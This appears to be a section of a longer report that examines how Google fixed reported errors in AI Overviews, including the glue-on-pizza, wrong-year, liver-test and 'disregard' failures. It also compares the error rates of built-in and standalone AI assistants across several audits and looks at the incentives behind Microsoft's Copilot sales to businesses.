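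## How Google repaired AI Overviews after public reports

Google doesn't publish the dates of its fixes to AI Overviews and has said that it doesn't comment on individual removals from Search. But press coverage of four failures between May 2024 and May 2026 gives rough dates for the first complaints and for Google's response, and records some of the errors that remained afterwards.

### How Google makes an AI Overview

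Google first decides whether a search should get an Overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an Overview should appear only when it adds something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in its quality. Google keeps the exact rules secret. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. They got an Overview for 64.7% of the searches that were questions and 9.5% of the others.

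If a search qualifies, Google passes snippets from its top-ranked results to a customised version of its Gemini language model. The model may also run related searches, for instance on a drug's side effects when someone has asked about its dose. It then writes an answer and links to pages that support it. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's documentation of these steps and of further checks before the answer appears.

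Engineers can make a repair at any of these stages.

| Stage | Possible repair | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Show no Overview for certain searches | A reworded search brings up the same bad answer |
| Retrieval | Exclude a source or rank it lower | The model finds the claim elsewhere or learned it in training |
| Generation | Retrain or replace the model, or change its instructions | The change introduces new errors on other subjects |
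| Citation and checks | Remove statements that the linked pages don't support | A linked page is itself wrong |

A repair at any stage can be case-level or general, and even a crude block can be general. If Google stopped showing Overviews for any question about drug doses, people would see fewer wrong doses, but they would also lose the correct ones.

### Glue and rocks, May 2024

Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within about two weeks people were sharing absurd examples. One Overview answered a question about how many rocks to eat by recommending "the right rocks" for their minerals. Another suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off.

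Google published an explanation about a week after the answers began to spread. It said that almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before, and that few web pages treated the question seriously. One page on the topic was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The advice to put glue on pizza came from a discussion forum. Google also said that many faked screenshots had circulated, including some about smoking while pregnant. A company that relies on public complaints therefore has to work out which of them are real.

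Google said it doesn't simply fix queries one by one, and it reported "more than a dozen technical improvements". Those it described included better detection of nonsensical searches, limits on satire and potentially misleading forum posts, and tighter rules on when health searches get an Overview. All of these affect when an Overview appears or which sources it uses, and none alters the model itself. They were still meant as general fixes, since a limit on forum posts affects many answers that nobody had complained about.

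Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, reports that Google repeated its advice to put glue on pizza after the original mistake had been publicized. When The Verge asked how much glue to use, Google gave the same advice and linked to a Business Insider article about the mistake. A filter for jokes and forum posts wouldn't catch this, because the article was journalism that accurately quoted a bad answer. When Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune tried similar searches in June, they got no Overview.

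To repair AI Overviews, Google may have relied heavily on showing fewer of them. BrightEdge, a marketing firm, found that the share of searches showing an Overview fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures because BrightEdge had used a narrow set of searches and included people who had opted out.

The limit on Overviews for nonsensical searches also seems to have loosened since. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, reports that Google often shows an Overview when a search matches no web pages or looks like a typing mistake. Some of these Overviews just tell the user that the search looks like random typing, which is harmless and arguably helpful. But Google had said that searches on topics with little good information were one cause of bad answers, and had promised to show fewer Overviews for them.

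In the same 2024 post, Google said it had found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with Overviews. The policies cover harmful or obscene content, so the figure leaves out ordinary factual errors, such as a wrong date. It also includes only violations that Google found.

### The wrong year, May 2025

On 28 May 2025, Android Authority (2025) reported that AI Overviews were giving the year as 2024, an error users had been noticing for several days. Mehta (2025) got the same answer on the morning of 29 May, and Google fixed the error late that day.

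Search Engine Land (2025) collected several faulty answers to other questions about dates. One Overview both confirmed and denied that it was 2025. Another correctly denied that it was 2021 but gave a date that was two days old. A repair limited to the question "Is it 2025?" would have missed these errors.

Google told Android Authority that it was working on an update for "this type of issue", so it may have planned a broader repair than the one it made on 29 May. Particle.news' *Google Patches AI Overviews After Falsely Reporting Year as 2024* (2025) reports that Google wouldn't explain the cause, and that the search analyst Lily Ray criticised the company for fixing such glitches one at a time.

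A general fix for this error should have been unusually easy. Google can give the model the current date with every search, and it can automatically test the model on thousands of date questions because a computer can always calculate the right answers. Google has no comparable way to check medical advice.

### Liver tests, January 2026

The Guardian reported at the start of January 2026 that AI Overviews were giving dangerous health advice. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated 2 January. In one example, the Overview for a search on the normal range for liver blood tests listed many numbers with little context and did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, pointed out that it also failed to warn that people with serious liver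 disease can have normal results.

On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the Overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Its reporters then tried "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", using a common abbreviation for liver function test, and still got Overviews. Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, which reprints the Guardian's article, says Google was reviewing these new examples. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) also reports that Google removed Overviews only for the phrases the Guardian had flagged.

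Google appears to have fixed only the individual cases, at least at first. It said that it makes "broad improvements" when Overviews miss context, but nine days may have been too short to finish one. If so, blocking the two phrases would have been a sensible temporary measure.

Removing the Overview did not necessarily give patients the missing context, either. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) found that the two searches now produced short excerpts from ordinary results, so someone looking up liver test ranges may have found only a different list of numbers. Hu and colleagues audited questions about pregnancy and baby care and found medical safeguards, such as advice to consult a doctor, in 11% of AI Overviews but only 7% of featured snippets.

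Google left up other Overviews that the Guardian had criticised, including some about cancer and mental health that experts had called "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". It said the Overviews linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. It also told Gizmodo that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". Google didn't say which information, if any, was inaccurate.

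The Guardian later challenged the point about expert advice. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory accused Google of playing down warnings that its medical answers may be wrong. The 11% figure from Hu and colleagues supports this criticism, though some of their questions may not have needed a safeguard.

### "Disregard", May 2026

In May 2026, just after Google began releasing a redesigned search page, searches for "disregard", "stop" or "ignore" no longer showed the usual dictionary definition. They returned an AI Overview that misinterpreted the word, followed by a lot of blank space. Engadget's staff reproduced the fault (*Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore*, 2026). In a private browser window, one attempt brought up the correct definition and the next failed.

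Google acknowledged the problem by 22 May and promised a fix. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the cause on a podcast that PPC Land (2026) summarised. Google had been adding definitions for many more words in many more languages, and "the system thought it was a command instead of a definition". A language model receives its maker's instructions and the user's words as text, so it can confuse the two. Google had fixed the bug by 26 June, when the podcast came out.

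Reid also said that Google responds to such reports by assembling a team, which works out whether the problem is a bug or a systemic weakness in quality and then starts on a fix. Google gives medical and financial searches extra scrutiny before it launches a change.

### How quickly Google acted

| Failure | Time from press report to action | What Google did | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
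| Glue and rocks, 2024 | About a week | Limited satire, forum posts and when Overviews appear | The glue advice returned in June |
| Wrong year, 2025 | One to two days | Corrected the answer | Unknown, as Google didn't explain the cause |
| Liver tests, 2026 | Nine days at most | Removed Overviews for two phrases | Overviews for reworded searches, and others the Guardian had criticised |
| "Disregard", 2026 | Between a few days and five weeks | Fixed the bug | No known examples |

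These delays are short compared with the 100 days that browser makers in Jo's study took on average to patch a security flaw, although blocking a phrase is much less work than writing a patch. Bundling didn't stop Google from responding to bad publicity.

Google repaired the two harmless-looking bugs, the wrong year and the missing definitions, more completely than the liver answers, as the earlier distinction between mocked errors and plausible ones would lead us to expect. But the difference could also come from the difficulty of the repair, since it is easier to establish that the year is 2025 than to settle what a patient needs to know about liver tests. Reporters wrote about all four cases, so they don't show how Google treats errors that never reach the press.

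### Whether the answers became more accurate

General fixes should show up in tests on questions that nobody had complained about. The New York Times and Oumi, an AI start-up, ran such a test twice, in October 2025 and February 2026. They used 4,326 Google searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, so the share of wrong answers fell by 40%. A six-point change is far too large to be chance in a sample of this size.

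Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 between the two tests. That upgrade probably explains much of the gain, though Google may have changed other parts of the system. According to PPC Land, Reid said Search and the Gemini app run on the same underlying models. Google's efforts to make its standalone assistant better than ChatGPT can therefore also improve AI Overviews, even if few people would leave Search over a bad Overview.

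The share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked pages didn't fully support them, rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44). One Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The Times gave the year as 1986, and the linked pages either didn't support Google's date or conflicted with it.

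A better model doesn't automatically choose better links, and it may need the web pages less because it learned more facts in training. The result fits the view that Google improved the part of AI Overviews that it shares with its other products and neglected the part that only Search needs, but two tests by one company can't prove that.

Google said that the study had "serious holes", that SimpleQA was a flawed benchmark and that the questions didn't reflect what people search for. The last objection is a fair criticism of the error rate. Few people ask Google about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, and Overviews may do better or worse on everyday questions. It is a weaker criticism of the reported change between versions, since even an unusual question can show that one version answers it better than another.

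Search Engine Land also estimated that Google may give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, assuming that all of its more than 5 trillion searches a year get an Overview. If only 13.7% do, the share Xu and colleagues found across all their searches, the estimate falls to about 7 million an hour. Both figures assume that the error rate on SimpleQA applies to ordinary searches.

Xu and colleagues used more typical searches, drawn from Google's own lists of trending topics. They split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the linked pages. The pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. About 4.1% conflicted with a linked page, and the other 7.0% didn't appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the 11.0% figure isn't an error rate.

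The 11% also doesn't show that Google's links improved after Oumi's test in February. Oumi judged whether the pages fully supported a whole answer, so a single unsupported detail made the answer fail. The two results are closer than they look, because if an answer contained six claims, each with an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, about half of such answers would fail (1 − 0.89^6).

### The 2026 health audit

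Agnoli and colleagues published the largest test of health answers in October 2026. They put 3,611 questions to Google over three days in September and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI had released to test chatbots. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria for each one, which add points for what a good answer should include and subtract points for what it should avoid. One criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Another takes away 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

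An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned. Suppose a question gives 7 points for one piece of advice and 5 for another, and deducts 8 for a dangerous claim. An Overview that includes only the first piece of advice scores 58%. If it also makes the dangerous claim, it scores −8%.

| Measure | Result | Overviews graded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points earned, all criteria | 38.2% | 3,474 |
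| Points earned for accuracy | 54.2% | 3,016 |
| Points earned for completeness | 21.6% | 2,922 |
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 93.4% | 861 |
| Contained a claim that physicians had flagged as inaccurate or potentially harmful | 22.2% | 2,065 |
| Referred an emergency with appropriate urgency | 94.9% | 413 |

The low scores come mostly from omissions. Even on accuracy, missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points and false statements for 11%. The failure to warn liver patients that normal results don't rule out disease was also an omission.

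The 22.2% applies only to questions for which physicians had named a specific claim to avoid, such as advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. That share is about 460 Overviews, or 13% of all Overviews graded. The general check for errors missed many of these claims, since 28% of the Overviews that passed it contained one.

Google handled emergencies well for a search engine. It failed to convey enough urgency in about 21 of the 413 cases, though any of those failures could be fatal.

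The questions were unusually long for searches. Half had more than 31 words, the longest had 899, and 1,445 were conversations with several turns that the researchers had joined into one search. The completeness score is probably harsh, because physicians had written the criteria for chatbot replies, which tend to be longer than an Overview. To check whether length explained the results, Agnoli and colleagues looked separately at 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer. The combined score for accuracy and completeness on these was 39.6%, close to the 39.3% for the full set, although 44 words is still long for a search.

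OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model did the grading because 41,180 criteria were too many to grade by hand. In a test on 3,000 chatbot answers, it agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). But that test covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many questions. About 85% of the audit's criteria were specific to one question, and the test didn't measure how well GPT-4.1 grades those.

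The audit can't show whether Google's repairs worked, because nobody put the same questions to Google before January. A score of 38.2% could be a big improvement on 2025 or a decline. Agnoli and colleagues have published their questions and code, so others can repeat the test. Repeating it soon would be useful, since Google announced a move to Gemini 4 Hydrogen in Search in November 2026, after the audit. The test would become less useful over time if Google tuned its answers to the public questions.

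### Weak incentives or a hard problem

Some of these errors are hard to prevent, even for a company that badly wants to avoid them. After Google limited the use of forum posts and satire in AI Overviews, the glue advice returned through a news article. When Google added dictionary definitions, it broke some existing ones.

The audits also suggest that better sources would help less than expected. Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than others, and that Overviews without links scored about the same (40.4%) as those with links (39.2%). Gemini may write many answers mainly from what it learned in training and look for links afterwards, in which case excluding a bad website would often leave the bad answer in place. Agnoli and colleagues also consider other explanations, such as outdated web pages, but can't distinguish between them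 with their data.

Technical difficulty explains the liver case less well, because Google could withhold bad answers about liver tests without solving the harder problem of writing good ones. Search engines have long been good at recognising that two phrases mean the same thing, so Google could easily have extended its block from "liver function tests" to "lft". Perhaps it was still working on a broader repair, or its clinicians thought the remaining answers were acceptable.

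Google does withhold Overviews on some other subjects. In 2024 it said it aims not to show them for hard news, and Xu and colleagues found much lower rates on politically sensitive topics. But in the September audit, it showed them for nearly every health question. These Overviews lacked links more often on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%). Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to switch Overviews off when a question is too complex or risky, and call this an easy step.

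Incentives could explain the difference. Politicians and newspapers notice a bad answer about themselves and complain loudly, whereas a patient who gets false reassurance may never find out. But Google may also have had innocent reasons. News changes by the hour, so it is hard for any model to keep up, and a blanket ban on health Overviews would also remove thousands of useful answers, including most of those that told people to get emergency care. The evidence doesn't show how much weight Google gave each reason.

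The record fits a mix of both causes. Difficulty explains why errors keep appearing and why some return after a repair. Weak incentives better explain why Google made narrow repairs where a broader one was easy, though the liver searches are the only clear example.

Google's replies show that it reads press reports and acts on some of them. Google has also repeatedly said that it tries to improve whole groups of searches, but its replies don't show that these general fixes worked. Its claim that the "vast majority" of Overviews are accurate could mean an error rate of 9% or 0.1%. In 2025 it reported "major gains" in factuality without giving a figure. The lawsuits over AI Overviews may give Google legal reasons to say little about individual answers, but they wouldn't stop it from publishing an overall error rate before and after each repair.

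## Error rates of built-in AI and of assistants people choose

Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews often leave out important health advice, but they didn't ask an assistant that people choose the same questions. These omissions could therefore reflect a weakness of AI in general. If bundling weakens the incentive to fix errors, built-in AI should make more errors than the assistants people choose, or improve more slowly.

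### What a fair test needs

To compare error rates, each product has to answer the same questions, because some are far harder than others. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup.

Researchers also have to repeat the test over time. *Sell First, Fix Later* predicts that products with more users start out worse but improve more, so a single comparison could be misleading.

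Ideally, the test would compare two products from one company, such as Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews. Suppose Gemini's error rate falls from 20% to 12% in a year while that of AI Overviews falls from 24% to 20%. A better shared model would have helped both, so Gemini's additional four-point drop would suggest that Google had worked harder on the product people choose.

Such differences are hard to detect with a short list of questions. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 700 questions per product to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 15% error rate, but the best-known comparisons used 30 or 40.

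### False stories spread by governments

In mid-July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested chatbots and search engines on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each story, they asked one neutral question about whether the event had happened and one that assumed it had. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

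According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, an answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these counted as a complete failure, and one that did only some counted as muddled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the number of answers of each type.

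| What they tested | Number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six chatbots | 180 answers | Debunked about three-quarters, and 12 (7%) didn't challenge the falsehood |
| Links from four search engines | 120 first pages | 18 (15%) had only false information among the relevant links |
| AI summaries from three search engines | 62 summaries | Debunked a majority, but failed to challenge the falsehood more often than the links did |

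The built-in summaries therefore did worse than both the chatbots and the links beneath the summaries. The test favored the links, though, because a page of links passed if even one relevant result didn't repeat the falsehood.

Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the story. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than 15 and usually failed to debunk it. DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, fell between the two. The three search engines showed 62 summaries in total, so Bing must have shown between 9 and 14, and a single answer changes its score by at least 7 percentage points.

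The chatbots' average doesn't show how each company's built-in AI compares with its own chatbot. AI Overviews would have matched that average by debunking about 20 of their 27 stories, which fits NPR's description, so Google's built-in product may have been about as good as the typical chatbot. Bing's summaries were probably worse. For Copilot to have done as badly as they did, the other five chatbots would have had to debunk at least 80%. That is possible, but Copilot scored close to the average in an earlier NewsGuard audit. Even precise scores for each product would be weak evidence, because with about 30 questions each, two products have to differ by roughly 25 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

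The scoring may also have favoured the chatbots, because they write longer answers. One question asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and said only in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. A late caveat like this can make an answer count as muddled rather than as a complete failure, and a short summary that repeats the same falsehood is less likely to include one. The share of stories debunked is therefore a fairer measure than the share of complete failures, and the summaries did worse on that measure too.

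Google's summaries did better than DuckDuckGo's, even though Google doesn't let users turn AI Overviews off. People who use DuckDuckGo have mostly sought it out, and they can switch its summaries off or see fewer of them. If captive users were the main reason for bad summaries, Google's should have been the worst of the three. But Google also has far more money to spend on AI, which may have outweighed any weakness in its incentives.

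### What the companies did next

Microsoft received a list of the searches Bing had failed on, and those searches no longer produce an AI summary. Microsoft seems to have fixed only the listed searches, much as Google removed Overviews for two phrases about liver tests, though nobody has reported what happens when a user rewords the questions. Removing the summaries probably helped people who make those exact searches, since Bing's summaries had mostly failed to debunk the stories and a page of links usually contains at least one that doesn't repeat the lie.

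Google told NPR it had already updated some of its responses, but it objected to the method and called the questions "rare". DuckDuckGo said it asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them continuously.

A search engine can withdraw a summary without most users noticing, because the links are still there. A chatbot has to reply with something, so its maker must either improve the answer or have the chatbot refuse, and users will notice a refusal. Withholding an answer, the simplest fix for an error, is therefore easier in a built-in feature than in a standalone assistant, whatever the company's incentives.

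### Gemini and AI Overviews on everyday questions

The British consumer organisation Which? tested both of Google's products and four other AI tools in 2025, asking each 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Its experts assessed the answers for accuracy, clarity, usefulness, relevance and ethical responsibility, and combined the results into one score.

According to TechRound, Google's built-in AI Overviews scored 70% on these questions, about the same as its Gemini app (69%) and higher than ChatGPT (64%), the best-known standalone assistant. Perplexity, an AI search service that people seek out, scored highest, at 71%. Copilot scored 68% and Meta AI 55%.

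The combined score may hide differences in accuracy, since a clearly written answer can make up for a wrong figure. Forty questions are also too few to rule out a moderate gap. But built-in AI scored one point higher, which is evidence against the hypothesis that it is much worse.

### Two rounds of BBC tests

BBC journalists tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on news questions in December 2024 and again in May and June 2025. The second round was part of a study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). Testers told each assistant to use reporting from the tester's own organisation where possible, then checked the answers for problems with accuracy, sources, context and the separation of fact from opinion. A BBC/EBU toolkit defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

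In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37%. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) gives first-round figures of over 60% for Gemini and just above 40% for Perplexity. Since the overall figure was 51%, Copilot and ChatGPT must have averaged about 50%. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much each assistant improved.

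| Assistant | December 2024 | May–June 2025 | Approximate fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | Over 60% | About half | At least 10 points |
| Copilot and ChatGPT, on average | About 50% | About a third | 17 points |
| Perplexity | Just above 40% | About a third | 8 points |

Gemini and Copilot, whose makers also build AI into dominant products, improved on accuracy, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't. The share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. Gemini's problems with missing context also fell, from 36% to 5%, and Copilot's problems with sources fell from 27% to 10%.

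The two rounds were not equivalent, so these results are at most weak evidence against the idea that bundling slows improvement. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, so its lack of progress is not surprising. Gemini started with the most errors, so it had the most room to improve. The BBC evaluated 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, or about 90 and 60 per assistant, so a change of less than about 15 percentage points could be chance. Gemini's gain in accuracy is larger than that, but Perplexity's overall gain isn't.

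The broadcasters also tested only the assistants, not AI Overviews or Bing's summaries. Their results can show how Google treats a product that competes directly with ChatGPT, and bundling should matter least for such a product.

In the multi-country round, about 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant issue, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Nearly all of that gap came from problems with sourcing. The four had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, from 18% to 22%. Weeks after Pope Francis died, all but Perplexity told at least one broadcaster that he was still Pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

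Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. Evaluators found such unfounded or uncheckable attributions in 54% of its answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU suggests that the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's reporting may have prompted these attributions. If so, people who ask questions without that instruction would see this fault less often.

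### NewsGuard's audits

Two months after the second BBC round, Gemini was among the best chatbots in a different test. NewsGuard (2025) named the chatbots in its August 2025 audit for the first time, after a year of publishing only anonymous results. Gemini repeated false claims in 17% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 40% for ChatGPT and 47% for Perplexity, as The Decoder reports. Only Claude had a lower rate, at 10%.

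Each chatbot got 30 prompts, so Gemini led ChatGPT by seven answers and Copilot led it by one. One prompt was about a fake news report, with AI-generated audio, in which the head of Moldova's parliament called Moldovans a flock of sheep. Euronews (2025) lists Copilot and Perplexity among six chatbots that repeated the story as fact. Claude also did, despite having the best overall score.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots' average rate of false claims rose from 18% to 35% in a year, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. It links the change to chatbots gaining access to live web search. If a refusal counts as a failure, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. A refusal doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a story is true, but it doesn't mislead them either.

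By January 2026 the average error rate across 11 chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), though the claims tested were new. The 2026 results that name individual products don't consistently favour either built-in assistants or those people choose. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked voice assistants to read out false claims. ChatGPT did so 45% of the time and Gemini 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined. Alexa+, the safest of the three in this test, is also the most clearly bundled, because it comes on speakers that many people bought before it existed.

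*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, July 2026) reports a test of 11 chatbots on pro-China falsehoods. ChatGPT gave the fewest false answers, 13% across English and Mandarin, so it no longer trailed Gemini. But the audit lists its Gemini as version 2.0, although Google had put Gemini 3 into Search by February. If the listed version is correct, the test compared an outdated Gemini with a recent ChatGPT.

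### Why the rankings conflict

| Test in 2025 | What the figure measures | Gemini | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which? | Overall score, higher is better | 69% | 68% | 64% | 71% |
| EBU, all countries | Answers with a significant issue | 76% | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| NewsGuard, August | Answers repeating a false claim | 17% | 37% | 40% | 47% |

Gemini was the worst of these four in the broadcasters' study and the best in NewsGuard's, while Perplexity was the reverse. Both results can be right, because the tests measured different abilities. The broadcasters penalised an accurate answer if its links didn't support it. NewsGuard tested whether chatbots would repeat false claims, and according to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, a third of its prompts imitated someone deliberately trying to get false content.

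Scores also depend on which publishers an AI company can use. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, found that ChatGPT and Gemini used no BBC sources for news. IPPR's *Revealed* says AI companies pay some outlets, use others for free and leave out those that block them. In Canada, where broadcasters are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, 58% of the sources ChatGPT gave Radio-Canada were Wikipedia pages. The EBU thinks the lawsuit may be the reason. A poor sourcing score may therefore reflect a legal dispute rather than a lack of effort.

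Repeating a test doesn't remove all of these problems. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that chatbots give different answers weeks later partly because fact-checkers have published corrections in the meantime. An assistant can therefore seem to have improved only because the web has better information. NewsGuard avoids this by testing new claims each time, but then an assistant's score may improve only because the new claims are easier.

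Built-in summaries and chatbots are also hard to compare because they may not run the same model in the same way. A search engine has to produce its summary before the user scrolls past it, and must do this for an enormous number of searches that bring in no subscription fees. Google therefore has good reason to use a faster and cheaper version of Gemini in Search than in its app. In Which?'s *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Josh Wilson describes AI Overviews as "not quite the same thing as Gemini".

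Adjusting for all of that difference would be a mistake, because the choice of model is partly a result of the incentives in question. A better model adds to the cost of every answer, like the extra checks in the earlier example. If few people leave Search over a bad summary, Google has less reason to pay for a better model. But it may also choose a cheaper model for speed, since people like fast results and Google would have to keep its summaries quick even if every user were ready to leave. Error rates alone can't separate these reasons. Google's internal comparisons of models for Search might, if they showed that it had turned down a more accurate model that was just as fast.

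### Products that are both built in and chosen

The Gemini app and Copilot are hard to classify as either built-in or chosen, since some people seek them out and others use them because they were already there. A poor audit score for either one therefore can't be attributed to captive users, and a good score may be due to competition with ChatGPT.

Comparisons between two products from the same company are more informative, but the results so far are mixed. Google's summaries did roughly as well as its app in the test by Which?, while Bing's summaries did badly on propaganda and Copilot probably did better. Microsoft may have less to gain from improving Bing's summaries because Bing has far fewer users than Google. That would be a reason to expect companies to neglect small products, whether or not they are bundled.

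None of these tests followed a built-in feature and a chosen assistant through repeated rounds, so they provide almost no evidence of which improves faster. The charity Full Fact has used a method that could provide it. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its fact checkers asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and their first report covers 22 of the questions. Daily repetition shows whether a wrong answer was a one-off and would show roughly when a company corrected a persistent error. If Full Fact asked Google Search and the Gemini app the same few hundred questions every day and reported half of the errors to Google, it could see which product Google repaired first and whether the unreported errors disappeared too.

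## Office software, where the buyer is not the user

In a workplace, the person who runs into an AI error rarely decides whether to keep paying for the AI. An executive buys Microsoft 365, an administrator chooses the settings, and an employee finds that Copilot's summary of an email thread gives the wrong delivery date. The employee can stop using Copilot, but the employer keeps paying for the licence. The employee can hardly switch to another office suite alone when their colleagues all share files in Word and Excel.

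### How complaints reach Microsoft

A large employer can complain far more effectively than any of its employees. Suppose 20,000 employees each notice two Copilot errors a year and report one in fifty to the help desk. The help desk gets 800 reports a year, enough to see that many of them are about dates. At the same rates, a firm of ten people gets one report every two and a half years, which is too few for anyone there to spot a pattern.

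The large employer also has a support contract, an account manager and a renewal date. At the list price of $30 a month each, 50,000 Copilot licences cost $18 million a year. Some of that money covers the cost of running the AI, but one such customer's threat not to renew could still justify the $3 million fix in the earlier example. Millward reports that the number of customers with more than 50,000 licences grew more than eightfold in the year to October 2026.

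The customer may prefer to bargain for a lower price. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, many buyers now pay 20% to 40% below list price for Copilot. Microsoft offers these discounts to increase sales, not to make up for errors. But an executive who hears that Copilot gets dates wrong could accept a discount as compensation, and the employees would keep getting wrong dates.

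Administrators can decide who gets a paid licence, but some of their other controls are narrow. In April 2026 Microsoft let them remove the ordinary Copilot app from work computers. According to *New IT admin policy* (Microsoft, 2026), this works only if the computer also has Microsoft 365 Copilot and the user didn't install the ordinary app and hasn't opened it for 28 days. Users can reinstall it afterwards. The policy removes a duplicate app, which is little help to an administrator who distrusts Copilot's answers.

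Administrators have even less control over Copilot Chat, the basic assistant included with a Microsoft 365 subscription. In November 2026 Microsoft began limiting how much people without a paid Copilot licence can use some of its features. *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026) explains that administrators can neither see nor change the limits, which may vary during the day. A help desk may therefore struggle to tell whether an employee has reached a limit or found a fault.

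Smaller customers can influence a vendor if somebody combines their complaints. Microsoft had planned to switch on usage-based billing by default for new subscriptions to Copilot Business, its version for firms with up to 300 seats. It postponed the change to 1 December 2026 and then, in November, to between January and March 2027. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026) quotes Microsoft as writing, "We heard your feedback". The feedback came from the companies that sell and manage these subscriptions, each of which may hear from hundreds of small firms. But the feedback was about charges, and customers notice an unexpected bill much more easily than a wrong date in a summary.

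### What Microsoft loses when people give up on Copilot

Microsoft sells Copilot to businesses in several ways, and the cost of a dissatisfied user differs between them.

| How the business pays | Price or scale | If employees stop using it | If the employer wants to drop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot Chat, within Microsoft 365 | No extra charge | Microsoft loses no revenue | The employer can't cancel it separately |
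| Microsoft 365 Copilot licence | $30 a month at list price, often $18 to $24 | Microsoft loses nothing until renewal | Microsoft loses the whole fee |
| E7 suite | Millions of paid seats | Microsoft loses nothing until renewal | The employer has to renegotiate the package |
| Copilot Credits | Varies with use | Microsoft loses revenue at once | The employer stops buying credits |

Microsoft has the clearest reason to keep the buyer satisfied when it sells Copilot under a separate licence, because it loses revenue with every cancelled seat. When an employee stops using Copilot Chat, Microsoft even saves some computing costs. But Chat also gives people a first impression of Copilot, and an employee who finds it unreliable is unlikely to ask for the paid version.

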